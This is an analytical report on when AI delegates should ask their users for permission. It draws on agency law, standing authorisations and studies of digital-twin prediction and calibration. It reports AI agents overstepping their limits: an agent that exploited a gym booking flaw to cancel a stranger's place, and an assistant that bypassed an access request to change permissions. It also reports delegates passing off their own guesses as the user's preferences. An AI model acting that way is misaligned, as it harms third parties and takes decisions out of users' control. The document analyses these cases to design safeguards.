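The requirement to ask permission has an exception for people nobody can reach. Dworkin accepts that a doctor who finds an unconscious, bleeding man may rely on what the man would have wanted. The man loses nothing when the doctor doesn't consult him, because he would have consented then if asked. A delegate is in a similar position if its user is unreachable on a plane when the airline cancels her connection and the last seats on the next flight are selling. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI systems that model how a particular person thinks, recommends keeping such emergency exceptions narrow, with a record and a justification that someone can review afterwards.

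### A delegate that is never wrong

Suppose a delegate always knows what its user would answer. Its chance of error is zero, so the expected loss from acting is zero at any stakes. Asking her would give it no new information, and she would have no mistakes to undo. Under the three earlier rules, it should never ask. If it still seems that the delegate should sometimes ask, the reason can't be uncertainty about what she would choose.

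Reordering soap without asking seems fine partly because we imagine that the user has already told the delegate to do her shopping. If a shop predicted perfectly that she would buy soap today, charged the card it had on file, and sent the soap, she would get what she would have bought at the price she would have paid. She could still reasonably object, because she never asked the shop to buy things for her.

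Part of an apology's value is that the person decided to make it. Suppose a delegate knows that its user would want to apologise to a friend if it reminded her of what she said at dinner. If it sends the apology without reminding her, the friend receives a message of regret from someone who hasn't thought about the dinner since. Reminding her, or drafting the message for her to send, would take only a few minutes of her time. The same applies to a present, because the friend values that she chose it.

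The main difficulty with letting a delegate resign from its user's job is responsibility. People hold the user to the consequences of leaving because she chose to leave. If the delegate resigns for her on Thursday, having correctly predicted that she would do so on Friday, she can truthfully say that she never resigned, and her employer can't tell whether to start looking for a replacement. Her colleagues, landlord and next employer also need to know that the decision was hers.

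Voting is the least straightforward case. A perfectly predicted ballot has the same effect on the count as one the user marks herself. But an election is supposed to record what voters decided, and counting forecasts instead, even perfect ones, would make it unnecessary for them to decide anything. British voters can appoint a proxy to vote for them, and shareholders routinely do, but the voter has to make the appointment.

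A critic can reply that the delegate in these examples predicts too little, because one that knew everything about its user would also know which decisions she wants to make herself. Enoch mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. A delegate that predicted both his willingness and his resentment would ask. On this account, permission matters only because people care about it, and wanting to be asked is another preference for the user model to learn.

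This reply explains a good deal, but it doesn't fit the shop case well. Even if the shop also correctly predicts that she wouldn't mind having her card charged unasked, it is still relying on her hypothetical consent, now to that practice, and she still hasn't decided anything. The reply also leaves out other people. Her friend and her employer need her decision, and they can't inspect a forecast of it. It is unclear whether the permission view has any force when she wouldn't mind and nobody else is relying on her, and with soap it may have very little.

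### What an agent may infer from instructions

Agency law deals with the same problem between people. An agent acts for a principal, and courts decide which of the agent's acts bind the principal. Under the American rules, summarised in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority to do something if she reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated to her, that the principal wants her to do it. The principal can communicate through words or conduct, and authority to do a task usually includes the steps needed to complete it.

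To act for its user, a delegate needs a prediction of what she wants, and something she said or did has to support that prediction. Suppose she writes, "Get me to Leeds for the two o'clock meeting." The delegate has authority to choose a train and pay an ordinary fare, even if it is only 80% sure which train she would pick. Suppose it has also worked out, with 99% confidence, that she will want to sell her season ticket next month. It has no authority to sell the ticket, because she has communicated only about the trip to Leeds.

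A principal can also ratify an act afterwards, and it then counts as authorised if she knew the important facts when she ratified it. This resembles the reversibility view's recommendation to act and then notify the user. It is also a reason to include the doubtful point in the notice, since the user can't knowingly approve something the delegate left out.

A user may have to honour a purchase she never authorised. Under the rules on apparent authority, a seller can hold a principal to a deal if the principal's own conduct led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent could make it. A spending limit that only the user and her delegate know about may therefore not protect her. She is safer if her payment card declines anything above the limit.

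The Restatement treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents, so its rules apply to an AI delegate only by analogy. They are still useful as a design. A delegate that followed them wouldn't ask about every step, but it would act on a prediction only if something the user had communicated supported it.

### A place on the waiting list

ABC News reported the Australian gym case on 10 August 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* describes what happened. A man named Andrew found booking gym classes a chore and gave the job to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, which found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked whether there was a way to move up the waiting list for a class later that week. The agent discovered that the booking software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation,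 and it tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list. Andrew moved from fourth to third. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* reports that he took the first place, but the agent's message, quoted by Tom's Hardware, gives third.

Andrew told the agent to put the other person back, but it couldn't. He then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

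Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent treated this as an instruction to do it. It then chose a method that no reasonable human assistant would have thought he wanted. Andrew couldn't have authorised that method anyway, because users can delegate only the powers they have, and the other member's place wasn't his to give up. His permission would have moved the responsibility to him without making the cancellation acceptable.

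Andrew's case is weaker evidence for the permission view than it first appears. He tried to reverse the cancellation, so a delegate that accurately modeled his wishes about methods as well as goals would have predicted his objection and left the list alone. The reversibility view also rules out the action, since the agent couldn't undo it and it affected a stranger. The early bookings distinguish the views better. If a user would be delighted to get such bookings and the delegate could cancel any of them at once, the threshold and reversibility views, applied to her interests alone, would let it make them. The permission view would require both her permission and the gym's before the delegate got round the gym's limit.

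It is also unclear who is legally responsible. According to IBTimes UK, three offences in Australia's Criminal Code cover conduct like this, and each requires proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Nobody had reported any charges. Andrew had asked for a place in a class. If an agent chooses how to do a task and its user finds out afterwards, there may be nobody who knew at the time that the act was unauthorised. An approval request would have changed this, because Andrew would have had to accept or reject the cancellation before it happened.

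The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber-security agency, advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve their actions, particularly when other people or outside services are involved. This is cautious advice for a period when agents take shortcuts, but users who followed it in full would give up much of what they want delegates for.

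### People who would rather not choose

People hire assistants so that they don't have to make every decision themselves. A user who makes ten small purchases a day and spends three minutes approving each one loses half an hour, and the delegate has saved her little more than the typing. Some decisions are also unpleasant to make. A host with one spare ticket may prefer that her assistant pick which of two friends gets it, so that she doesn't have to choose. If the delegate asks her anyway, she loses that option.

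The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that requiring people to make an active choice can be a form of paternalism, even though it seems to respect their freedom. Many people have a settled wish to leave the choice to someone they trust, and an institution that makes them choose anyway overrides that wish. Sunstein considers predictive shopping, in which a company sends people goods before they order them, as a case where good predictions could spare people decisions they don't want to make.

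The objection to requiring permission is strongest against a delegate that asks every time. If the delegate should ask out of respect for the user's decisions, then her decision not to be asked about soap deserves the same respect as her decision about which soap to buy. She can delegate a choice without losing control of it, as when she lets a friend order her dinner.

Evidence about what people want is thin. The Indian Express cites research, collected in a guide that the marketing professor Stefano Puntoni co-wrote, which suggests that people are most willing to adopt agents with moderate autonomy. Agents with too little seemed less useful, and agents with too much reduced people's sense of freedom and control. Puntoni speculates that people may come to see agents as extensions of themselves, and might then feel in control even of a highly autonomous one, though he doubts this is likely.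 These findings describe an average, and a user who wants no questions about groceries may still want to approve every message to her family.

Defenders of the permission view can accept that choosing not to choose is itself a choice, and that a user who tells her delegate to stop asking about soap has exercised her power over soap purchases. But they object to the delegate deciding on its own that she would rather not choose. The disagreement is therefore about users who would gladly hand over the decision but haven't said so. Asking them once is a small imposition, since a 3-minute question that covers 50 purchases takes less than 4 seconds per purchase.

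### Permission given in advance

A standing authorisation is permission the user gives in advance for a defined class of actions. It is the main compromise between asking every time and acting on a prediction alone, and its value depends mostly on how well the user defines the class.

A user's request is a poor definition of what an assistant may do. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a column by the product developer Vivek Vuppala, gives the example of an employee who asks her company's assistant to get her access to a dashboard, without saying what it may do to get it. When Vuppala's team tested such an assistant, a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Although nobody had told it to change the permissions or told it not to, the assistant skipped the access request it was supposed to file and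 tried to change them itself.

His solution is to authorise one named action on one named resource. Emily confirms exactly what the assistant will submit, the system records it, and the authority expires if the assistant doesn't use it. A different dashboard requires a new confirmation. The application that holds the data refuses any other change the assistant attempts, a check the gym's software didn't make. For riskier requests, the confirmation should require something the assistant can't produce, such as a fingerprint, so that it can't approve its own request.

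A personal delegate needs broader permissions than this, or its user will spend her time confirming its actions. Suppose she authorises it to buy rail tickets for meetings in her diary, from one retailer, for up to £80 each and £300 a month, until the end of December. Assume a wrong booking wastes 60 minutes, so the confidence cutoff is 0.95.

| What the delegate is considering | Confidence | Does the authorisation cover it? | What it should do |
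|---|---|---|---|
| The 11:00 to Leeds, £65 | 99% | Yes | Book |
| The 11:00 to Leeds, £65 | 80% | Yes | Ask which train she wants |
| The 11:00 in first class, £95 | 99% | No, it exceeds the limit | Ask for approval |
| A hotel in Leeds, £70 | 99% | No, it isn't a rail ticket | Ask for approval |
| The same train in January, £65 | 99% | No, the authorisation has expired | Ask whether to renew it |

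The delegate acts only when it has permission and is sure enough about the details. It can't exceed the user's spending limit even when its prediction is 99% certain, and an 80% guess is no more likely to be right because she has authorised it to buy tickets. If she takes 50 trips a year and spends three minutes approving each one, that takes 150 minutes. If she instead spends 10 minutes setting up an authorisation that covers 45 of the trips, and the delegate is confident enough to book them, she approves only the other five and spends 25 minutes in total.

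The spending limit also works when the delegate is wrongly confident, because the delegate can spend at most £300 a month on tickets as long as the card enforces the limit. The monthly limit matters as well as the limit per ticket, because the delegate could otherwise buy two £70 tickets where one £140 ticket would have needed approval.

Letting permission expire protects the user from her own earlier decisions. In another of Dworkin's examples, he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, and it would be unfair to make him sell at the old price on Wednesday. Unlike Dworkin, who never agreed to sell, the user did authorise the train tickets, but she did so based on what she knew at the time.

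A list of permitted actions works better than a list of forbidden ones, since no gym member would think to forbid cancelling other people's places. But a list of permitted actions still needs interpretation. If the user's meeting moves to York and her diary still says Leeds, the delegate again has to predict what she meant. Bonagiri and colleagues call the resulting problem the authorization gap, in which the system stays within a broad category of permission but does something the person would not have endorsed in context. In their example, Maya, a designer, lets an AI version of herself handle scheduling, and it commits her to deadlines that she would have questioned.

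They recommend a separate permission for each kind of act, which the person can inspect and withdraw. Maya might let the system draft messages but not send them, and attend meetings but not agree to deadlines. Dividing permissions more finely prevents some unwanted commitments, but it also produces more requests for approval, which people may start to accept without reading.

### Acts that other people take as hers

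Some delegates write in their user's style and speak for her to people who know her. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, call these twin agents and describe how they might represent a professional to her colleagues when she is away. They hold that a twin agent should never impersonate the person or commit actions on her behalf. This is the strictest position discussed here, since it leaves no room for a standing authorisation. The rule is part of their definition of a twin agent and comes from early design discussions for a system still being built, so they haven't tested whether it leaves people better off.

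Their main argument concerns the colleague who receives the message. If a twin agent tells him that its user opposes his proposal and he doubts it, the agent's picture of her may be wrong, he may not know her real view, or the language model may have made something up. He can't tell which from the message, and he can't learn over time when to trust the agent because he never sees her actual opinion. By contrast, a user whose delegate books the wrong train finds out by the time she reaches the station.

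Bonagiri and colleagues are more permissive. They regard delegation as common and often valuable, and they distinguish a travel assistant that books a flight from a system that reasons from Maya's documents and signs messages in her name. They treat a message signed by Maya, a message labelled as her twin's, and a message drafted by the twin and approved by Maya as three different social acts. They therefore recommend labelling messages so that recipients know which kind they have received, and asking for confirmation before high-stakes actions. A label would have solved part of the employer's problem with the unauthorised resignation, because the employer would have known to check with Maya.

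A user can give permission in advance for more serious acts than buying soap. An employee could tell her delegate, "If they cut my pay again, send my resignation." She has made the decision, her employer can rely on it, and she can withdraw the instruction before the pay cut. Advance permission doesn't work the same way for apologies. If she tells the delegate to apologise to her friends whenever she is rude, she has authorised every apology it sends, but a friend who receives one still has no reason to think that she regrets anything.

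## Do models know when they are wrong about a person?

The train calculations all start from the probability that the delegate is right about its user. The delegate has to estimate that probability itself, and the estimate is useful only if it is roughly accurate and lower for the predictions that turn out wrong. Even an excellent delegate can't be right every time, because people don't always make the same choice twice.

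### How well people repeat themselves

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistent people are. Its 2,058 American participants answered 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and purchases in three surveys a week apart. Two weeks later, a fourth survey repeated 88 of the questions, from 17 tasks such as judging a doctor's decision or saying whether they would buy a product at a given price.

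For yes/no questions, a pair of answers scored 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. For numerical questions, the score was 1 minus the gap between the answers divided by the scale's range, so answers of 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.83. On average, people's second answers scored 81.72% against their first.

The researchers also built a digital twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the person's other answers from the first three surveys. The twins scored 71.72% on the repeated questions, about 88% of the people's own consistency of 81.72%. Random guessing scored 59.17%, or 72% of human consistency, so the twins covered a little over half the distance between the two.

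A delegate can predict a person's choices more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose the user takes the 11:00 on 80% of mornings and the 07:00 on the others, for reasons her delegate can't see. Any two of her choices match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a delegate that always books the 11:00 is right 80% of the time. That is the best it can do, and its confidence in each booking should be 80%. Many of the repeated questions also came from psychology experiments, and a traveller choosing a seat for the fortieth time may be more consistent than the people who answered them.

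### Why the average answer looks accurate

Suppose five people rate how much they mind changing trains, from 1 to 7, and answer 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6. A twin that answers 5 for all of them is off by 0.8 points on average and scores 87%. Its answer is close to what people in general think, but it doesn't show which of the five minds most.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that real twins behave much like this one. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the Twin-2K-500 participants, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. Each twin received all its person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and answered the same new questions. The researchers then gave the model less information to see how much each part had helped.

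| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by only 0.002 over the 14 demographic facts, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation is a better measure of how well a twin predicts individuals, because the researchers calculated it for each outcome across people, so a twin can't raise it by predicting the average answer. It rose with more information, so the records helped a little. But Peng and colleagues compare the correlation of 0.197 to the one between height and intelligence.

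Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared twins with the average answer. Their baseline predicts each person's answer from the mean of other participants' answers to the same question, and uses no information about the person. They tested it on the data from Peng and colleagues' 19 studies and from three other sources, using each source's own accuracy score where it had one. The last column gives the share of the variation between people that the twins' predictions explain after the average answer to each question is subtracted.

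| Data | Twins' accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation between people that the twins explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 studies | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| 2016 US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| 40 social science studies | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The average answer did better in all four cases. A delegate can't always use this baseline, because there may be no data on how other people answered the question. But the result shows that a good accuracy score is weak evidence that a model knows a particular person. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that applied such twins. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six reported the average answer as a baseline.

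The twins' predictions did reflect something specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues paired each person in the 19 studies with the predictions of another participant's twin, the variation explained fell from 4.44% to almost nothing.

### How much of a person is predictable

People's inconsistency doesn't fully explain low figures like these. Ahn and colleagues took 49 questions repeated in Twin-2K-500, a median of about four weeks apart, and subtracted the average answer from each person's answers. The correlation between what was left on the two occasions was 0.612. Under their model of the answers, 61.2% of the variation between people is stable and 38.8% is unpredictable noise. The twins explained 5.28% of the variation, about 9% of the stable part.

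Only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points in the stable part come from general tendencies, such as a habit of giving high ratings. The other 54.8 are specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and coriander less. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question, which the twins never saw, recovered 58%.

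So a delegate that has watched its user choose trains can predict her next train much better than one that knows only her age, job and personality. The same delegate may know almost nothing about how she would choose a hotel. In Twin-2K-500, the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of the question-specific variation on ten questions about which policies people supported, and 0.4 points on 29 questions about other things, although people's answers were about equally stable on both sets of questions. Knowing someone's politics helps a lot in predicting her views on policy, and the records may have held nothing comparable for the other questions.

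Larger models did not close the gap. On the 19 studies, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other alternatives explained between 2.19% and 3.44% of the variation, less than GPT-4.1's 4.44%. Simple regressions did better. Ahn and colleagues fitted one for each question, using the same personal records and other participants' answers to that question. These regressions explained 15.35% of the variation in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the twins did. They had an advantage because they used the answers of similar people. A company with many users has the same advantage, at least for choices that many of them make.

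Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested newer open models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, about the same as GPT-4.1-mini's, and most correlations for single questions were below 0.30. On about half the tasks, the correlation was no higher than random answers could produce. The models also predicted answers that were too high for people who answered low and too low for people who answered high.

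### Unusual users and sensible twins

A model that leans towards the average makes its largest errors on people who are far from average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 Facebook users who had shared their posts and personality test scores. GPT-4 and three small open models read each user's posts and answered a 60-question personality questionnaire as if they were that user. The researchers converted the answers to a score from 1 to 5 on each of five traits.

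For openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 when it read the posts and 0.58 when it didn't. Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google, had an error of 0.47 without reading any posts. The main baseline, which drew a score at random from the general population's distribution, had an error of 0.68, but a random draw is easy to beat. The breakdown of GPT-4's error of 0.50 matters more than this comparison.

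| Users' openness | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

Half of these users scored 4.25 or more out of 5, so a model that assumed everyone was open-minded would do well on most of them and badly on the rest. Di Cursi and colleagues found that the posts sometimes helped, mostly with GPT-4, but not consistently, and that giving the models more text didn't steadily reduce the error. The models are old and the sample is small, but the result fits Zhang and Ma's finding with newer models. It means that a model can serve a user with unusual tastes much worse than its average error rate suggests.

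Twins can also give more sensible answers than the people they model. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to protect against a flu with a 10% risk of death. About 45% refused, but only 4% of the twins did. Yet a user who refuses a vaccine, or who always takes the slower train because she likes the view, wants her delegate to act on her choice even if a careful stranger would recommend another.

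### A twin that answers only above 75%

These studies measured accuracy, but a delegate also needs a way to identify which of its predictions are doubtful. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested a twin that used its confidence to decide when to hand a question back. The 88 participants, who take paid surveys online, each answered 25 questions about their background and then three surveys of 15 to 19 questions on subjects such as crime, immigration and health costs. OpenAI's GPT-4o used these answers to predict how each person would answer 43 more questions on a 7-point scale.

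Language models write text in short pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token. The system used the probability that GPT-4o assigned to its chosen number as the twin's confidence. If this was above 75%, the system entered the twin's answer in the survey. Otherwise, the worker answered the question. For the experiment, workers also answered the questions that the twin had completed, before seeing its answers, so the researchers could measure the twin's error on every question.

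| | Share of answers | Average confidence | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin answered | 51.1% | 88.8% | 0.97 |
| Twin deferred to the worker | 48.9% | 51.0% | 1.47 |
| All | 100% | 70.4% | 1.22 |

The error on deferred questions can also be calculated from the other two figures as (1.22 − 0.511 × 0.97) / 0.489, or about 1.48, which matches the published 1.47 apart from rounding.

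The filter separated better predictions from worse ones, but only modestly. In a 43-question survey, the twin answers about 22 questions and the worker about 21. Her answers remove about 31 points of error, compared with about 26 if the system had chosen her questions at random. Most of the improvement therefore came from simply asking her questions, and choosing them by confidence increased the error removed by about a fifth.

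Even that fifth may be weak evidence that the twin has learned about the person. Some questions get nearly the same answer from everyone, and a model can predict those answers confidently and closely without any information about who is answering. Chan and colleagues didn't compare the twin's predictions with the average answer, so their results can't rule this out.

The confidence figures were also too high. The largest possible error on a 7-point scale is 6 points, so if 88.8% of the twin's answers had been exactly right, the average error could have been at most 0.67 (0.112 × 6). It was 0.97. That means no more than 84% of the answers can have been exactly right, and even that would require every wrong answer to be at the opposite end of the scale. If the wrong answers missed by 2 points on average, only about half were exactly right. A near miss may be good enough for a survey, but a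 delegate that is slightly wrong about which train its user wants will still book the wrong one.

Workers thought the twin was fairly accurate, but few would trust it fully. About 61% said its answers often matched their choices, and 1% said they always did. When asked how far they would trust such a twin to decide for them, 5.7% said fully, 42.0% said with some decisions but with oversight, 27.3% said only with minor decisions, and 25.0% said not at all. One worker said she would come to trust a system by using it repeatedly and seeing it choose as she would, which is a reasonable way to check a delegate. About half said they would definitely or probably use a twin in future, and 70.5% expected it to save them time.

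### Predicting what a reader will like

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, compared models' confidence with real behaviour. Readers of RTL.lu, a Luxembourg news site, can like or dislike each other's comments. The researchers gave a model 3 to 72 of a reader's past reactions, along with the comments, and had it predict the next one. The test covered 783 readers and 13,759 reactions. They used two small open models from the Ministral 3 family, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and took their confidence from token probabilities.

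As a baseline, the researchers used the share of likes among each reader's past reactions as the probability of another like. They also fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 57,185 reactions by 3,247 other readers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.20 means a gap of 20 percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error |
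|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of past likes | 59.0% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.064 |
| 3B model | 49.1% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.165 |
| 8B model | 53.6% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.200 |
| 3B model, fine-tuned | 70.9% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.009 |
| 8B model, fine-tuned | 75.8% | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.006 |

Before fine-tuning, the 8B model was 74% confident on average and right 54% of the time. It was nearly as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence was almost no help in choosing which predictions to check. The model was less accurate than counting likes, and both were less accurate than predicting a like every time, which would have been right about 61% of the time. The larger model was more accurate but worse calibrated. With longer histories, the untuned models became more accurate but less confident.

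Fine-tuning fixed the calibration almost completely and widened the gap between confidence when right and when wrong from 3 points to 12. The test readers weren't in the training data, so a developer could calibrate a delegate on other people's choices before its user starts using it.

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect in Ahn and colleagues' data. Two twins trained by other researchers on people's survey answers recovered less of the question-specific variation than the same models had before training. The results probably differ because Schwager and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same task. Among the social science studies, one fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variation on studies in its training data. On new studies it explained 0.73%, while an untuned model explained 1.77%.

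The Luxembourg results come from small models working in a difficult language, on comments without the articles they responded to. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a commercial Google model, got 68.7% right without extra training, more than either of the untuned small models. But Google's interface doesn't expose the model's probabilities, so Schwager and colleagues couldn't test its calibration.

### Ways to get a confidence figure

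Token probability is the easiest to collect, because the model calculates it anyway. But it measures how likely the model is to use certain words, while a delegate needs to know how likely the content is to be right. If a model puts 45% on "the 11:00" and 35% on "11 a.m.", its real confidence in the later train is 80%, but a delegate that reads only the first answer will take it as 45%. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question about which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. One method gave 0.59 to both the wrong answer, "Convex", and the right answer, "Concave lens", but 0.82 to "Concave". Making the model pick a number from a fixed list, as both Chan's and Schwager's teams did, avoids most of this problem, but their results show that it doesn't prevent overconfidence.

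The delegate can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. A 2023 study by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found these numbers surprisingly well calibrated, according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), but they depended on the model and the exact wording of the request. *Calibration Is Not Enough* found that larger models' stated confidence changes less when the wording changes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may have learned confident phrasing in training without a matching internal estimate of its uncertainty. It adds that people may trust precise numbers too much, even when the numbers are accurate on average.

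Models also tend to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that a model was consistently more confident in answers presented as its own than in answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, its confidence was close to zero when they appeared to come from the user and as high as 60% when they appeared to come from the model. A simple experiment for delegates would be to have the model rate a proposed booking as if somebody else had suggested it. The paper's tests used questions with one correct answer, so nobody knows whether this would help with preferences.

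A third method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about another model's internal workings, uses 20 attempts and takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Counting answers by their meaning solves the wording problem but requires 20 calls to the model. The result also depends on how much randomness the designer allows, and users can't set this on some models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.

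Agreement between a model's repeated answers can be a poor guide to whether it is right, especially when it is predicting what a person wants. If a model believes that most travellers prefer late trains, it may answer "the 11:00" in 19 attempts out of 20 for a user it knows nothing about. The 95% measures how firmly it holds its view of travellers in general. Toubia and colleagues saw similar uniformity across people. Given a choice between a safer lottery and a riskier one with a bigger prize, their participants were split, but every twin chose the safer one.

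Finally, a designer can train a second model on past predictions and people's real answers. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained this way on trivia questions ranked answers to a new set of questions well but set its cutoff in the wrong place. *SYN-DIGITS* describes a layer that corrects a twin's predictions by learning how twins' answers relate to people's. It improved the correlation with individuals by up to 50%, which would raise a correlation of 0.20 to 0.30. A correction is useful only if it adds information about the person. Zhang and Ma found that adjusting twins' answers to match the overall spread of human answers made the correlation on single questions worse.

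A second model needs many real answers, and one user provides few. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a rule that, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, uses past cases to set the cutoff for a chosen error rate. The rule includes a margin for chance, which is large when there are few cases. A delegate that handles 50 trips a year would need more than a year without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%.

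### What overconfidence costs

Suppose the delegate assigns an 80% probability to its user wanting the 11:00, but its predictions at that confidence are right only 60% of the time, the same 20-point gap as the untuned 8B model's. A wrong booking wastes 10 minutes and a question takes 3. The delegate books because it calculates an expected loss of only 2 minutes. The true expected loss is 4 minutes, so it should have asked. Each such booking takes an average of one minute more than asking would, or 50 minutes over 50 trips.

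The table gives the same calculation for other stakes, in minutes.

| Loss from a wrong booking | Expected loss by the delegate's estimate | True expected loss | What the delegate does | Time wasted by overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Books | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | Books | 1 |
| 14 | 2.8 | 5.6 | Books | 2.6 |
| 30 | 6 | 12 | Asks | 0 |
| 60 | 12 | 24 | Asks | 0 |

When a mistake wastes less than 7.5 minutes, the delegate is right to book even if its prediction has only a 60% chance of being correct. When a mistake wastes more than 15 minutes, the delegate asks even if it is 80% confident. Overconfidence therefore changes the decision only when a mistake wastes between 7.5 and 15 minutes, and it never wastes more than 3 minutes per booking on average.

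Overconfidence wastes much more time when the delegate's stated confidence is near 100%. If the delegate is 96% confident but would be right only 76% of the time, it books the hard-to-rebook train without asking, which wastes 11.4 minutes on average. The gap is still 20 points, but the true error rate is six times the stated one instead of twice. Makers should therefore check a delegate's very confident predictions most carefully.

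If the delegate's confidence were off by the same amount every time, the maker could correct it, for example by treating every 80% as 60%. The delegate would then ask about the 10-minute train, but it still couldn't identify which of its bookings were likely to be wrong. Measuring the error requires asking the user about some decisions that the delegate had high confidence in.

### The strongest current models

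A brief literature search in October 2026 found no test of whether a 2026 frontier model (one of the most capable available) is well calibrated when it predicts a particular person's choices. The closest studies each cover part of the question. Ahn and colleagues tested the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tested Claude Sonnet 5's confidence, but only on factual questions, with 99 short-answer questions per model. That paper excludes subjective advice and claims whose truth changes over time, which together make up much of what a delegate has to predict.

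Two studies of newer models suggest that the problem remains. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether frontier models can tell when a user's stated preferences are enough to settle what to do. They systematically failed, and the paper warns that a delegate built on them could act without the user's authorisation and present its choices as her preferences. If the user in the train example had said that she likes to arrive early but hates getting up early, the delegate could book the 07:00 as though she had chosen it.

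Ning and colleagues found the same weakness in phone agents working from Jordan Avery's history. The agents had the most trouble identifying details that were missing from the history and that only Jordan could supply. This is a simpler test than calibration, since an agent doesn't need an exact probability to detect that the number of dinner guests is missing.

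## Do agents ask useful questions, and can users answer them?

A delegate that knows it is unsure still has to pick the right question, ask it in time and get an answer it can use. Most tests of these skills use programming tasks, because researchers can remove details from a request and then run the finished code to check whether it meets the full request. A programmer who doesn't say how to round a number leaves the same kind of gap as a traveller who doesn't say when she wants to leave.

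### Prompting a model to ask

The simplest way to get an agent to ask questions is to tell it that it may. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave agents shortened descriptions of 500 software problems and found that no model asked for the missing details unless the prompt told it to. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also has the agent rate its doubt about the request from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and requires it to ask if the rating reaches a cutoff. Prompting relies only on the model's own reading of the request, so the model can't ask about a gap it hasn't noticed.

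Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, measured how many gaps agents miss. They used 419 incomplete programming requests, each with a list of the questions an agent should ask, and 80 complete requests that needed none. They tested agents based on four models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini), one from Google and one from xAI. Each agent could ask up to five questions per request, and a language model judged whether each question matched the list. These are the averages for the four agents:

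| Method | Share of needed questions asked | Share of asked questions that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 19% | 42% |
| Separate detector of missing information | 24% | 33% |
| Ask when sample programs disagree | 28% | 17% |
| CONTRA | 38% | 45% |

Prompted agents did not ask four in five of the needed questions. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of its questions on the list, at 59%, but it asked only 15% of those it needed. Some questions that weren't on the list may have been useful, so the last column probably slightly understates the quality of the questions.

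### A second model that looks for gaps

An agent working on a task may not notice that it has started guessing. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) therefore uses a second agent to watch the work and decide whether information is missing while the first agent writes the code. On software problems with details removed, this pair solved 69.4% using Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions.

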